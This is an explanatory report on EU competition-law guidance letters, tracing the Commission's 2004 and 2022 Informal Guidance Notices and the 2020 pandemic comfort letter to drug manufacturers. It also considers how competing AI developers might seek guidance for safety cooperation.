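# European Commission guidance letters on new competition law questions, and their use for AI safety cooperation

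## EU competition law and the return of individual guidance

A guidance letter is a published, non-binding statement in which the European Commission explains how EU competition law applies to an existing or planned agreement or practice that raises a new or unresolved legal question. The Commission is the EU's executive and its main enforcer of competition law. Its competition department, DG Competition, receives requests for guidance. The current rules are in the *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022), which replaced a 2004 notice. Lawyers call both the Informal Guidance Notice, so this report calls them the 2004 Notice and the 2022 Notice.

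Companies want such letters because EU law normally leaves them to judge for themselves whether their cooperation with other companies is lawful. If they judge wrongly, the agreement is void, the Commission can fine them up to a tenth of their worldwide turnover, and customers who paid too much can sue. Where no court or authority has dealt with the question, a law firm's opinion is partly a guess at how the Commission will see it, whereas a guidance letter contains the Commission's own reasoning.

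Competing AI developers have questions of this sort. They may want to exchange information about threats, agree on common safety tests, or go much further and agree to slow down development. Each of these is joint action by competitors, which is suspect under competition law.

### What the law prohibits

The two central rules are Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Until December 2009 they were Articles 81 and 82 of an earlier treaty, and older documents use those numbers. Both articles apply to "undertakings", the EU law term for any entity engaged in economic activity. Legal form does not matter, so a non-profit that sells access to a product is also an undertaking.

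Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between undertakings, decisions by associations of undertakings, and "concerted practices" if they may affect trade between member states and have as their object or effect the prevention, restriction or distortion of competition. A concerted practice is coordination that stops short of an agreement. The prohibition is broad enough to cover non-binding recommendations. In 2004, for example, the Commission prohibited a scale of minimum fees that the Belgian architects' association had recommended to its members.

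"Object" and "effect" are alternatives. A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by nature that the authority does not have to prove its effects on the market. The standard cases are price-fixing and the division of markets between rivals. The European Commission's *Ten Years of Antitrust Enforcement under Regulation 1/2003* (2014) describes a less obvious case. Three large Slovak banks agreed to close the accounts of a Czech company that offered foreign exchange services in Slovakia and needed those accounts to operate. The company allegedly had no Slovak licence, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in 2013 that this was irrelevant to whether the banks had infringed Article 101. The Court has also held that an agreement can restrict competition by object even if the parties also pursue a legitimate aim.

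For every other agreement, the authority has to show a restriction by effect by comparing competition under the agreement with the competition that would have existed without it. The Commission did this in its 2007 MasterCard decision, which concerned the fees that banks charge each other when a customer pays by card. It found that the common fee raised what retailers paid, and the EU courts upheld the decision.

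An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful. Article 101(3) lifts the prohibition if four conditions hold together:

1. The agreement improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. The restrictions are indispensable to achieving that benefit.
4. The agreement does not allow the parties to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

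Failing one condition is enough to lose the exception. In 2008 the Commission ruled against members of CISAC, the umbrella body of the societies that collect royalties for composers. The societies argued that their arrangements gave music users a single place in each country to obtain a licence. The European Commission's *Report on the functioning of Regulation 1/2003* (2009) sets out the reply: the societies could offer that convenience without the restrictions, so the restrictions were not indispensable, and they also eliminated competition between the societies. (In 2013 the General Court, the lower EU court, annulled part of the decision on a different ground, namely that the Commission had not proved a concerted practice.)

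The burden of proof follows the same division. An authority that alleges an infringement must prove it. An undertaking that relies on Article 101(3) must prove that its agreement meets all four conditions, and it may fail to do so if the agreement's benefits are real but hard to measure.

Article 102 prohibits undertakings from abusing a dominant position, although holding one is lawful. Familiar forms of abuse include predatory pricing, refusal to supply, and tying the sale of one product to another. A company can also ask for guidance on Article 102, but cooperation between competitors falls mainly under Article 101.

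The Commission may fine an infringing undertaking up to 10% of its total worldwide turnover in the preceding business year. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is therefore €2 billion. Most fines are well below the 10% limit.

Article 101 can apply to companies with head offices outside the EU. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), a case about North American and Nordic producers, the Court of Justice held that its application depends on where the parties implement their agreement, not where they made it. In *Intel* (2017), the Court accepted that EU competition law also covers conduct abroad if its effects in the EU are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. Two Californian developers who agree on how they will release their models to European customers therefore have to take Article 101 into account.

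### From notification to self-assessment

For forty years companies could ask the Commission for approval in advance, and in practice they had to. Regulation 17 of 1962, the first set of enforcement rules, gave only the Commission, not national authorities or courts, the power to apply the exception in what is now Article 101(3). A company that wanted the exception notified its agreement to the Commission and waited for a formal exemption decision.

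The Commission could not keep up with notifications. Its 2009 report describes a significant backlog, with officials working on notified agreements when they could have been pursuing serious infringements. A defendant in a private lawsuit could also stall the case by notifying the disputed agreement to the Commission, because the national court had to suspend the case if it was unclear whether the exception applied.

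The Commission responded by closing 90% of notifications informally, often with a comfort letter, a short administrative letter telling the company that the Commission saw no reason to act. These letters were already in use by 1980, when the Court of Justice ruled on their legal status in a group of perfume cases. *The Revised Informal Guidance Regime Brings Little to the Table* (Ünekbas, 2022) links their origin to the growing workload of the 1990s, which is too late, but the workload does explain why the Commission relied on them so heavily. The Commission also sent "discomfort letters", in which, according to Ünekbas, it closed the file by assuring the company that its conduct was not an enforcement priority. The company then knew that the Commission would leave it alone, but not whether its agreement was lawful. Very few agreements ever received a formal exemption, and many of the rest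 stayed in what the Commission later called "legal limbo".

Regulation 1/2003, which took effect on 1 May 2004, abolished notification. Since then, an agreement that restricts competition has been valid from the start if it meets the four conditions and void from the start if it does not, and no prior decision is needed in either case. National competition authorities and national courts apply Articles 101 and 102 in full alongside the Commission. Companies must work out for themselves whether their agreements are lawful, which EU lawyers call self-assessment.

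The European Commission repeats the justification in the 2022 Notice: undertakings know their own facts best and have plenty of material to help assess them, including court judgments, past decisions, guidelines, and "block exemption" regulations that declare whole categories of agreement lawful. The reform also freed officials for other work. Between May 2004 and the end of 2013, the Commission adopted 122 decisions under the competition rules, 59 of them on cartels, the secret agreements between rivals that it regards as the worst infringements. National authorities informed it of another 665 planned decisions.

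In exchange, companies lost almost all access to official confirmation that they were complying with EU competition law. A national competition authority may decide that it has no grounds for action, but it may not declare that an agreement complies with EU law, and its decision does not bind other authorities or the courts. Article 10 of the regulation does let the Commission formally find that Article 101 or 102 does not apply, if the public interest of the Union requires it. The Commission reported in 2014 that it had not yet used this power, and added that Article 10 was not there to serve the interests of individual companies. The law firm Noerr still knew of no such decision in 2022 (*European Commission changes its policy on providing guidance*).

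Only recital 38 survived. A recital is a paragraph in the preamble of an EU law that explains the law but creates no rights of its own. In recital 38, the legislature linked legal certainty to innovation and investment, and recognised that companies facing genuine uncertainty over novel or unresolved questions may wish to seek informal guidance. The regulation left the Commission free to give that guidance but did not oblige it to do so. Both notices rest on this rather thin foundation.

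The European Commission is revising Regulation 1/2003, which may change the legal basis for guidance letters. It consulted the public on policy options between July and October 2025, according to its *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), citing a presentation to member states, reported that the Commission planned to publish a proposal in the third quarter of 2026.

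### Eighteen years without a letter

The Commission issued the 2004 Notice together with the new system, to explain when it would answer an individual question. Law firms disagree about whether companies ever used the option to ask. Noerr wrote that companies "hardly ever used" it, while Rivas, in *EU*, a commentary for the law firm Bird & Bird, wrote that the procedure "was never utilised".

The Commission's own documents show that companies rarely sought guidance under the 2004 Notice and that the Commission never issued a guidance letter. In 2009 it reported "very few approaches", none of which came close to meeting the conditions. A footnote in 2014 again reported only a few approaches to date, none of which qualified. When the Commission opened a consultation on a revised notice in May 2022, it stated that it had never issued any informal guidance under the old one, as Agence Europe's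 *Call for feedback on revised antitrust ‘informal guidance notice’* (2022) recorded.

The reason so little came of it is harder to establish, partly because the Commission has given two different explanations. In its press release of October 2022, which survives in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Competition* (2022), the Commission blamed only the strict criteria. In 2009 it had blamed a lack of demand. Businesses had told it that they felt no need for formal guidance, and a number of lawyers said that clients were not asking them for many more formal opinions on Article 101(3) than before the reform. In the Commission's view, the few who did come forward wanted the old individual comfort letters, which the 2004 Notice was meant to rule out.

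The evidence for low demand is decent but not overwhelming. It comes from a consultation with 45 submissions, and some respondents disagreed, saying that uncertainty had deterred companies from investing or had led them to restructure deals as mergers, which still get a formal decision. Some also wanted letters for complex products and markets, although the European Commission says they gave no concrete examples. Strict criteria can also reduce the number of requests without the reduction being recorded, because a company that expects a refusal does not ask for a letter.

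A third explanation is that a request under the 2004 Notice was, in Ünekbas's words, an "all-loss, no-gain" situation. The company had to describe its plans in detail, and the Commission could keep the information and use it in a later investigation, so a company with a doubtful agreement would have been reporting itself. The most it could hope for in return was a letter with no binding force.

In a footnote to its 2009 report, the Commission explained that it imposes more than symbolic fines only where the case law or its own practice has already established that the behaviour is an infringement. It concluded that companies acting under genuine legal uncertainty were not at risk of a fine. Because guidance letters were available only in cases of genuine uncertainty, any company that qualified for one was already fairly safe from the penalty it feared most, and so had less reason to ask.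 The company still faced the risk that a national court would declare its agreement void or award damages, but a letter offered little protection against that because it did not bind national courts.

The Commission's own reluctance probably also mattered. Rivas suggests that officials feared a return of individual exemptions "by the back door", and the Commission later confirmed that they did.

### Why the Commission changed its mind

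In May 2022 the European Commission published a call for evidence, *Anti-competitive agreements and abuse of a dominant market position*, with the draft of the new notice. The Commission explained that in 2004 it had deliberately kept the criteria for guidance letters narrow, so that the notification system would not in effect return. After eighteen years it considered this "very strict approach" no longer justified. Companies had accepted self-assessment, the method had been tested, and a few individual answers would not bring back the old backlog of notifications.

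The Commission also pointed to demand for individual guidance, for which it had better evidence than in 2009. Support had come up in its evaluation of the block exemptions for cooperation between competitors, published in May 2021, and in a consultation on competition policy and sustainability, which it reported on that September. Companies that want to cut pollution together face an awkward legal problem, because the benefit goes largely to the public while the restriction falls on a particular market. General guidelines at the time gave them little help.

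The Commission expected the new text to help mainly businesses involved in "emerging ways of doing business" and businesses facing a crisis. It also reasoned that, because it would publish its answers, other companies in a similar position could use them in their own self-assessment, and authorities across the EU would apply the rules more uniformly. On this view, a guidance letter is a small piece of general guidance based on one company's facts, which is also how the Commission reconciles such letters with a system designed to end individual approvals.

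The consultation ran for four weeks, and the Commission adopted the 2022 Notice on 3 October. The main changes to the text are modest. A question now counts as novel if existing law and guidance do not answer it clearly enough, whereas before it counted only if they offered no clarification at all. The Commission may also now consider whether the agreement serves the Commission's priorities or the interests of the Union. As before, nobody is entitled to an answer.

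Ünekbas, writing nine days later, found most of this cosmetic and expected the Commission to complain again about companies' reluctance to seek guidance. That prediction was too pessimistic, since the Commission issued two guidance letters in July 2025. But they came almost three years later, and two letters are few for a market of some 450 million people. The complaint about the bargain is also still partly valid, because the Commission may use what an applicant tells it to open an investigation.

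The COVID-19 pandemic also influenced the revision. Both law firms noticed this, but the problem statement in the call for evidence does not mention it. During the pandemic the Commission started writing to companies again, sending comfort letters under a temporary framework. The first, in April 2020, went to a group of competing drug manufacturers. Noerr thinks this experience showed the Commission that many more situations called for guidance than it had foreseen in 2004. The timing supports this idea, because the Commission withdrew the temporary framework on the day it adopted the 2022 Notice and directed companies in any future health emergency to the new procedure.

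## The 2020 comfort letter to Medicines for Europe

In its first pandemic comfort letter, the Commission told competing drug manufacturers that their plan to coordinate production and stocks raised no concerns under Article 101. It replied two days after the formal request. The full text is public, including the conditions the Commission attached to this unusually close cooperation.

### The shortage and the request

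A Covid-19 patient on a ventilator can need up to 50 different medicines, including sedatives, painkillers and muscle relaxants, sometimes for several weeks. At the start of April 2020, eleven European countries were short of such drugs and twelve more expected to be, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *European doctors running low on drugs needed to treat Covid-19 patients* (2020). The Bureau had obtained a letter in which Stella Kyriakides, then the EU's health commissioner, asked drug companies to raise production with "extreme urgency".

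Uncertainty made the shortage worse. Hospitals and distributors could not tell how far the virus would spread, so they risked ordering too little or stockpiling too much. If manufacturers all reacted to the same shortages, they might switch to the same few drugs and leave others scarce. Plants also lose time cleaning machinery whenever they change products, so it can be more efficient for a site to make only one medicine. To divide up production, the companies needed to know each other's stocks and plans, which competitors should normally keep to themselves.

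Medicines for Europe, a Brussels trade association for makers of generic drugs, started a project on the problem in late March. It was a natural applicant because between 70% and 90% of intensive-care medicines were off-patent, according to its *Lessons Learned from COVID-19* (2022). Its press release on the letter (Medicines for Europe, 2020) put its members' share of the European market at 67%. It applied on behalf of those members and any other manufacturer that took part, then or later.

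On 2 April Kyriakides and Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, called on manufacturers to increase capacity and work together. The association made its submission on 6 April. Olivier Guersent, the head of DG Competition, signed the reply on 8 April. The Commission published it on 29 April, according to *European Commission resurrects comfort letters to combat COVID-19* (2020), by the law firm Bristows.

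### What the manufacturers could do together

The plan was broad. As the European Commission's *Comfort letter* (2020) describes it, the manufacturers intended to:

- model demand for Covid-19 medicines;
- identify existing stocks and production capacity across Europe;
- move production and stocks to where actual or projected demand was highest, and possibly coordinate distribution as well;
- supply each other with active ingredients;
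- decide jointly which site should switch to which medicine, or expand;
- keep adjusting all this as shortages and surpluses appeared.

Much of this coordination would normally be hard to defend. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted that it could go as far as market sharing, a standard restriction by object.

The European Medicines Agency's *Summary on discussion of ICU project* (2020) explains how the project worked. The association and one of its members, Accord Healthcare, hired the consultancy A.T. Kearney to run it during April and May. The consultants used forecasts of deaths to estimate each country's weekly demand for 17 injectable drugs. They assumed that everyone who died had been on a ventilator, that 75% of ventilated patients died, and that each patient spent 14 days on the ventilator. On those assumptions, 300 expected deaths imply 400 ventilated patients and 5,600 patient-days of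 medication.

For the supply estimates, each manufacturer was to tell A.T. Kearney how many kilograms of each active ingredient it could produce over the next two months. These figures were the commercially sensitive part of the exercise. The demand estimates used public data on the pandemic and none from the companies.

### The safeguards

The Commission required the group to stay open to any pharmaceutical manufacturer that wanted to join. Without this condition, the participants could have used the project to gain an advantage over rivals outside it. The association invited every company licensed to sell injectable forms of the medicines, including non-members. By 22 April, the organisers had approached 90 licence holders.

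The participants also had to keep minutes of all their meetings and give the Commission copies of any agreement they made. This would provide a record to check if someone later alleged that the project had been a front for a cartel.

The letter's most detailed rules covered information exchange. Manufacturers could exchange confidential business information only where this was indispensable to the project's aims. The association or an outside third party would collect the data, and participants would receive only aggregated figures. But two companies could not use a total for Europe to decide which of their factories should switch to making a muscle relaxant. For discussions of that kind, the Commission offered a "controlled forum" in which manufacturers could share sensitive information to the extent necessary. The Commission promised to contribute to these discussions, with help from the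 European Medicines Agency and national health systems where relevant, but did not set out in the letter how the forum would run.

None of this dealt with information that governments give to the industry. At a closed meeting on 22 April, national medicines regulators worried about giving manufacturers the regulators' own demand figures, which have high marketing value, according to the European Medicines Agency.

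The letter excluded discussions of prices and any other coordination that was not strictly necessary. The Commission also gave its assurance on condition that participants did not raise prices unduly beyond any increase in their costs. This condition is unusual because it limits what each company may charge on its own as well as what the companies may agree. The exclusion of price talks mattered in practice because companies that had been planning production together could find themselves bidding against each other in a joint EU purchase of intensive-care medicines. The Commission was preparing that purchase, and by late June Medicines for Europe was raising concerns about the tender in its *Call for tenders SANTE/2020/C3/29 for the supply of medicinal products* (2020).

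The cooperation had no fixed end date. It could last until the risk of shortages had passed, including in a possible second wave, and the Commission could tell the association when that point had come. Bristows thought this made the comfort rather limited, since the Commission seemed to be reserving the right to end the project unilaterally. In *Business Cooperation in Times of Emergency* (2020), the competition law professor Giorgio Monti made a related point about the Commission's emergency rules in general. He suggested that a clear term of, say, a year might have let companies plan production better.

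### What the Commission promised, and on what basis

The Commission concluded that the cooperation was unproblematic under Article 101. This goes further than saying that the Commission had other priorities. But the conclusion applied only in the "present exceptional circumstances", on the facts the association had described, and subject to the conditions. The Commission could withdraw the letter if those facts changed or proved wrong, and the letter gave no protection against private claims, as Morgan Lewis pointed out. Medicines for Europe's *Lessons Learned from COVID-19* (2020) calls the letter "a special ruling under EU competition law", which is too strong. The Commission had, however, consulted the national competition authorities before replying, so participants had less reason to fear that a national authority would open its own case.

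The letter does not make clear whether the Commission thought that the cooperation did not restrict competition, or that it did but met the four conditions of Article 101(3). Norton Rose Fulbright (2020), another law firm, took the first view, but the Commission's reasons fit the second better. The Commission relied on higher production and better supply, the sort of benefit the first condition requires, and on the cooperation being necessary to achieve them. The limit on price increases helped consumers share in the benefit, and competition was less likely to disappear because the group was open and temporary. But the Commission did not go through the four conditions or estimate how much competition would remain. A participant that had to prove in court that it met the conditions would have found some useful hints in the letter but would have had to supply the analysis itself.

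The Commission issued the letter under its *Temporary Framework for assessing antitrust issues related to business cooperation* (2020), adopted the same day, rather than under the 2004 Notice, which was still in force. In the framework, the Commission explained how it would assess cooperation to relieve shortages of essential products during the pandemic, and offered written comfort "exceptionally and at its own discretion". It distinguished between two levels of cooperation.

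The lower level was cooperation through a trade association, an independent adviser or a public body. Such an intermediary could arrange joint transport of materials, predict demand, add up the companies' production capacity, and ask each company separately whether it could fill a gap. The Commission considered this unproblematic even without an emergency, as long as no individual company's data went back to its competitors. It based that view on the then-current 2011 version of its Horizontal Guidelines, the general guidance on cooperation between competitors.

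At the higher level, competitors would exchange sensitive information and coordinate which site made which medicine. The Commission acknowledged that this is normally problematic, but it would accept such measures during the pandemic if they were objectively necessary to increase output, temporary, and no more extensive than the shortage strictly required. Encouragement or coordination by a public authority would also count in the companies' favour.

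Monti found the legal basis for this tolerance unclear. In the Temporary Framework, the Commission had written that such measures either would not be problematic under competition law or would not be an enforcement priority. The second wording, like the old discomfort letters, leaves open whether an agreement is lawful. The Commission used only the first in its letter to Medicines for Europe, which gave the association a better answer than the Framework guaranteed.

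Monti also asked how these comfort letters differed from the guidance letters that had been formally available since 2004. The main difference seems to be the condition for getting one. The 2004 Notice required a novel legal question, while the Temporary Framework required an urgent project. Legal uncertainty strengthened a request under the Framework but was not strictly required. The Commission therefore did not have to ask whether the question raised by Medicines for Europe was new, so its letter is poor evidence of how it applies the novelty test.

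Monti would have preferred a formal decision under the unused Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003. A decision would have given the companies more security and forced the Commission to explain its legal reasoning. He suspected that the Commission was wary of reviving notification. The American authorities gave fuller reasons without a binding decision. They promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days, and the Justice Department's first letter, on distributors of protective equipment, ran to eleven pages, compared with three for the Commission's letter.

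### The results and the second letter

It is uncertain whether the cooperation produced more medicine. Medicines for Europe reported in June 2020 that the project had increased supply, but the association was assessing its own work and gave no figures separating the project's effect from what each company would have done alone. The national regulators who saw the demand model in April had strong doubts about it. They considered it too simplistic, because it used averages that ignored regional hot spots and could not predict new waves of infection. The Commission's representatives replied that the predictions could still be useful in the absence of better data.

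Schinkel and d'Ailly, two economists at the University of Amsterdam, rejected the whole approach. They saw little reason to expect that collaboration between rivals would bring more supply, fair distribution or low prices, and thought competition authorities might have relaxed the rules partly for their public image. Their example was protective equipment, where a company that sees high demand can make more masks. The argument is weaker for intensive-care medicines, because the companies' particular worry was that they would all make more of the same drugs. Individual incentives do not fully solve that problem when no company can see the others' plans.

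The Commission issued only one other comfort letter during the pandemic. The European Commission's *Comfort letter* (2021), dated 25 March 2021, covered an online "matchmaking" event at which vaccine developers could look for suppliers and spare production capacity in private 20-minute meetings. More than 300 companies had expressed interest, some of them direct competitors. The organisers, who were running the event on the Commission's behalf, had been in contact with DG Competition since 19 March, six days before the letter. Competitors could meet if they kept a record of the topics discussed and shared no confidential information about their competing products, such as prices, costs or expansion plans. If they thought such an exchange was indispensable, they had to contact the Commission at least 24 hours beforehand. The letter did not cover any resulting deals, which the companies had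 to assess for themselves. The European Commission's *Daily News 12 / 07 / 2021* (2021) reports that the Commission applied the same principles to a second event in July 2021, on Covid-19 treatments.

The Commission issued only two letters in two and a half years, despite demand for more. According to Morgan Lewis, it had received numerous other requests by spring 2020, on subjects ranging from joint research to coordination of supply. Most companies received only oral guidance. In its press release of 8 April, republished by the Bulgarian employers' association BIA, the Commission explained that such guidance was sufficient in most situations.

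The Temporary Framework had no expiry date. The Commission withdrew it on 3 October 2022, when it no longer saw problems with the supply of essential products (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Temporary Framework for assessing antitrust issues related to business cooperation*, 2022). By then both projects had ended. Companies in a new health emergency would have to meet the conditions of the 2022 Notice, including the novelty test, so the route is now narrower in one respect than it was in 2020.

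### Why the answer took two days

The procedure took longer than its formal dates suggest. In the letter, Guersent referred to explanations that the association had given both before and after its submission.

Norton Rose Fulbright also thought the two sides had probably coordinated in advance. The Commission wrote in the Temporary Framework that it had received several requests in the preceding weeks, notably about critical hospital medicines, and used them as its example of the cooperation that might be needed. It was therefore drafting the general rules with cases like this one in mind. Since the project began in late March, the assessment probably took closer to one to two weeks.

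That is still very fast, and the Commission's involvement explains much of it. Its health department had asked manufacturers to discuss this kind of cooperation, and the European Medicines Agency had helped it identify the risk of shortages. DG Competition did not need to investigate whether the problem was real or whether solving it was in the public interest. It also did not need to predict how the companies would behave in private, because the Commission would steer the process and could step in. To Norton Rose Fulbright, the conclusion did not seem difficult to reach given the circumstances and the safeguards.

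Close supervision takes a lot of staff time, though. Norton Rose Fulbright and Bristows doubted in May 2020 that the Commission could supervise many agreements this closely, and the small number of letters suggests they were right.

Even without an emergency, competitors can do much of what was done in this case. They can talk to DG Competition before they file a request, let others join their group, keep minutes, and have a third party collect and aggregate their data. They can also seek a public authority's support. The association had started its project before the commissioners' call of 2 April, so the official request at least partly endorsed something the industry was already planning, although officials may have encouraged it informally before then. AI developers that wanted to pool information about threats could adopt most of these arrangements, and the lower level of cooperation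 in the Temporary Framework is a reasonable model for them.

The emergency mattered most for the joint decisions about production, which the Commission regarded as problematic in normal times. Even in the emergency, it accepted them because they were meant to raise output. Its later report on the pharmaceutical sector justified the cooperation by its safeguards and its objective, "jointly to increase rather than to decrease output" (European Commission, 2024). A pacing agreement, in which AI developers agree to slow development or delay a release until safety conditions are met, would reduce output, at least in the short term. The Temporary Framework did not cover agreements of that type. Monti noted that it left out industries where demand had collapsed and companies might want to coordinate closures, which he considered harder cases because they carry a greater risk to competition.

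## What a request must show and how the Commission handles it

Since the Commission withdrew its pandemic framework in October 2022, an urgent project has no longer been enough to get a written answer. A company must now show that its agreement raises a legal question without a clear answer, and that a public answer would add to legal certainty. The Commission may still decline. The 2022 Notice explains that a right to guidance would be inconsistent with self-assessment.

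A request for guidance must come from one or more undertakings that have made or intend to make the agreement in question, or from a company asking about its own conduct under Article 102. A trade association can also apply, as Medicines for Europe did in 2020, because the term "undertakings" in the Notice includes associations of undertakings. Customers, outside rivals and campaign groups cannot use the procedure to find out whether someone else's agreement is lawful.

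### The novelty test

Under point 7(a) of the Notice, the agreement must raise a question about applying Article 101 or 102 that existing sources do not answer clearly enough. There must be "no sufficient clarity" in the EU legal framework, including the case law of the EU courts, and too little public guidance of a general kind at EU level "in decision-making practice or previous guidance letters".

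"General guidance" almost certainly includes the Commission's guidelines, although the clumsy wording, read literally, might cover only guidance in past decisions and letters. Elsewhere in the Notice, the Commission counts guidelines among the materials that companies should use to assess themselves, and it offers letters only where uncertainty remains despite those materials. Since an applicant must show a gap in the guidance as well as in the law, the Commission can make a question ineligible by publishing guidelines that answer it, even if no court has considered the point.

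A request needs more than new facts. For example, two AI developers might agree on the price they will charge businesses to use their models. The product is new, but price-fixing is a restriction by object whatever the parties sell, so the Commission would have nothing to clarify.

Suppose several manufacturers agree to stop using a cheap but polluting material. Their customers pay more, while much of the benefit goes to people who never buy the product. This raises the legal question of whether benefits to outsiders count towards the fair share that consumers must receive under Article 101(3). The question would be the same for makers of detergent, cement or packaging. It was a good candidate for a guidance letter until 2023, when the Commission explained in its Horizontal Guidelines how such benefits count. A company that asked it today in this general form would probably fail the test.

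Facts still matter because the test concerns how the law applies as well as what it means. A rule that is clear for familiar products may be unclear for a new technology. The applicant then has to explain which condition or precedent the new fact makes hard to apply and why, not just show that nobody has done the same thing before.

Only EU-level sources count. A German court judgment or an informal opinion from the Dutch competition authority may help a company assess its own position, but it does not settle the question under the test.

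### The interest test

The Commission does not answer every unclear question. Under point 7(b), public clarification must also "provide added value with respect to legal certainty". The Commission judges this by one or more of four factors:

- the actual or potential economic importance of the goods or services, especially for consumers;
- whether the aims of the agreement are relevant to the Commission's priorities or to the interest of the Union;
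- the size of the investments that the companies have made or plan to make in connection with the agreement;
- how far the agreement matches, or is likely to match, a more widespread practice in the EU.

The Commission gives no thresholds or weights for these factors. "One or more" suggests that a request can succeed on a single strong factor, so a small investment need not rule out a request if the agreement is likely to serve as a model for a whole industry.

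The 2022 text added a new factor, relevance to the Commission's priorities or the Union interest. Ünekbas, who is otherwise dismissive of the revision, calls the reference to the Union interest a true novelty. The factor is broad because "the Commission's priorities" can include any policy the Commission is pursuing, such as climate policy, and not just competition enforcement. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *European Commission issues revised informal guidance notice* (2022), expected most agreements on green innovation to qualify. It quoted Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, as saying of sustainability agreements that "in the right cases, we're ready to give individual guidance".

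The last factor in the Notice is how common the type of agreement is, although Mayer Brown describes it as wider use of the goods or services concerned. An agreement about a niche product can therefore satisfy this factor if many companies are likely to copy the arrangement. The factor can conflict with the novelty test, since a practice that is already common has often come before a court or an authority. The best candidate is probably an agreement that few companies have made but many are considering.

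If a practice is largely confined to one member state, the national competition authority may be the better place to ask. The Notice leaves national authorities free to give guidance under their own rules, and some were already doing so before the Commission revised it. Mayer Brown reports that in March 2022 the Dutch authority informally approved a plan by members of an energy users' association to buy electricity jointly from a particular wind farm. It also approved a plan by network operators to use a uniform carbon price when valuing grid investments. The German authority reviewed agreements between food retailers on wages in the banana supply chain and on extra payments to farmers for animal welfare.

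### The reservation for enforcement priorities

A request that passes both tests can still fail under point 6, because the Commission gives guidance only if this is compatible with its enforcement priorities. The main purpose of Regulation 1/2003 is effective enforcement, and individual letters must not interfere with it. The Commission could therefore decline to answer an important, unresolved question because it needs the same officials for a cartel case.

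In the Notice's interest test, relevance to the Commission's priorities is one possible reason to answer a request. Under point 6, those priorities also limit every request, including those that score well on all four factors.

Ünekbas thinks this discretion discourages companies from applying, because they must describe their business plans in detail without knowing whether the Commission will consider the subject a priority. He adds that the Commission has no incentive to write a letter about a planned agreement that may restrict competition by object, because it can open proceedings instead. This second argument seems only partly right, because if the companies have not yet agreed on anything, there may be no infringement to pursue, and an unfavourable letter would be an easy way to stop a harmful plan and warn others against it. The argument is stronger for agreements already in force.

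### Requests the Commission will not consider

Points 8 and 9 of the Notice exclude a request if:

- the same or a similar question is pending before the EU courts;
- the agreement is the subject of proceedings before the Commission, a national court or a national competition authority;
- the question is hypothetical;
- the companies have stopped carrying out the agreement;
- the agreement is still a plan, and the planning has not reached "a sufficiently advanced stage".

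An applicant normally has to wait if its legal question is already pending before the Court of Justice or the General Court, even in another company's case. A case before the Commission, a national court or a national authority blocks a request only if it concerns the same agreement. For example, a German lawsuit about someone else's agreement does not block a request, even if the legal question is identical, unless the German court refers that question to the Court of Justice. Slaughter and May, in *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2022), and Noerr both make the restriction seem broader than it is by treating a similar question before a national court as an obstacle.

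Waiting for the EU courts will often make guidance unnecessary, because the judgment that removes the obstacle may also answer the question. The Commission says it will "normally" not consider such requests, which allows for exceptions, but it gives no examples.

Because agreements already in litigation are excluded, defendants also cannot use a request to stall a private lawsuit, as they could with a notification before 2004. A company cannot obtain a letter about a practice it has abandoned either, even if it wants one to defend itself against a claim for past losses.

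The Commission requires an advanced plan but does not define how advanced it must be. This is awkward for competitors. They need to work out the plan in enough detail that their question is not hypothetical, but detailed talks between them can themselves raise concerns under Article 101, especially if they exchange sensitive information. They can reduce this risk by having outside lawyers or a trade association draft the plan, and by contacting DG Competition early.

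Mayer Brown adds an exclusion that is not in the Notice, for mergers and joint ventures that companies must notify to the Commission under the merger rules. These companies will get a formal decision through merger control anyway, so they have little need for a letter.

### Preparing the request

Before filing, a company may discuss its intended request with DG Competition "informally and in confidence". Linklaters reports in *New Informal Guidance Notice* that the Commission added this step after the public consultation. The firm expects it to lead to more complete requests and less back-and-forth. It should also help a company find out early if its question is too general or already answered in an obscure passage of existing guidelines.

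The request itself goes to the Antitrust Registry at DG Competition, by post or email. There is no standard form, but the list of contents is long. The applicant should:

- identify all the undertakings concerned and give a single contact address;
- state the specific questions it wants answered;
- supply "full and exhaustive information" on every relevant point, with documents;
- explain why the questions are novel or unresolved;
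- explain why a public answer would add to legal certainty, using the four factors;
- give its own view, to the best of its abilities, of how Article 101 or 102 applies;
- declare that, to the best of its knowledge, the agreement is not the subject of proceedings before a national court or competition authority;
- mark any business secrets;
- add anything else that is relevant to the assessment.

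The applicant therefore has to argue that the law is unclear and also say what it thinks the law is. It weakens its claim that the question is open if it is too confident about the answer, and gives the Commission little reason to approve the agreement if it is too hesitant. The draft Notice required a legal assessment without qualification, according to Linklaters, and the Commission added "to the best of its abilities" to the final text because the assessment is difficult where there is little precedent. In a sensible request, the applicant would probably set out two or three plausible readings of the law, say which one it prefers, and explain what existing sources leave unresolved.

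Several companies can share the work of preparing a request by applying together. They still have to write most of a legal opinion on the agreement and gather the evidence that a self-assessment under Article 101(3) would need anyway. A company that has already done a serious self-assessment has much less extra work.

### How the Commission handles it

The Commission does not process a request that lacks the required contents. If the request is complete, the Commission works mainly from the information in the file, but it may also consult public sources, past cases and earlier guidance letters, and may ask the applicant for more information. In exceptional cases it may also question "other selected parties".

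Linklaters considers this power potentially the most problematic part of the procedure. The applicant's customers, suppliers or competitors are often best placed to say how an agreement would affect the market, but they are also the people from whom the applicant most wants to hide its plans. The Commission promises to safeguard confidential information but sets out no procedure for contacting them. For instance, it does not say that it will warn the applicant first. However, a letter based only on the applicant's description of the market could easily be wrong.

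The Commission may also share the file with national competition authorities and discuss its substance with them before it answers. This is sensible because the letter does not bind those authorities. An applicant whose agreement is legally doubtful may dislike this, since many enforcers could learn of its plans at once.

Officials must observe professional secrecy throughout, including during informal contacts before filing. But information from a request "remains available to the Commission", which can use it to open an investigation under Regulation 1/2003, even if the company withdraws the request. Ünekbas points out that the EU courts had already accepted that the Commission may do this, in cases such as *BVGD*, a dispute from the diamond trade.

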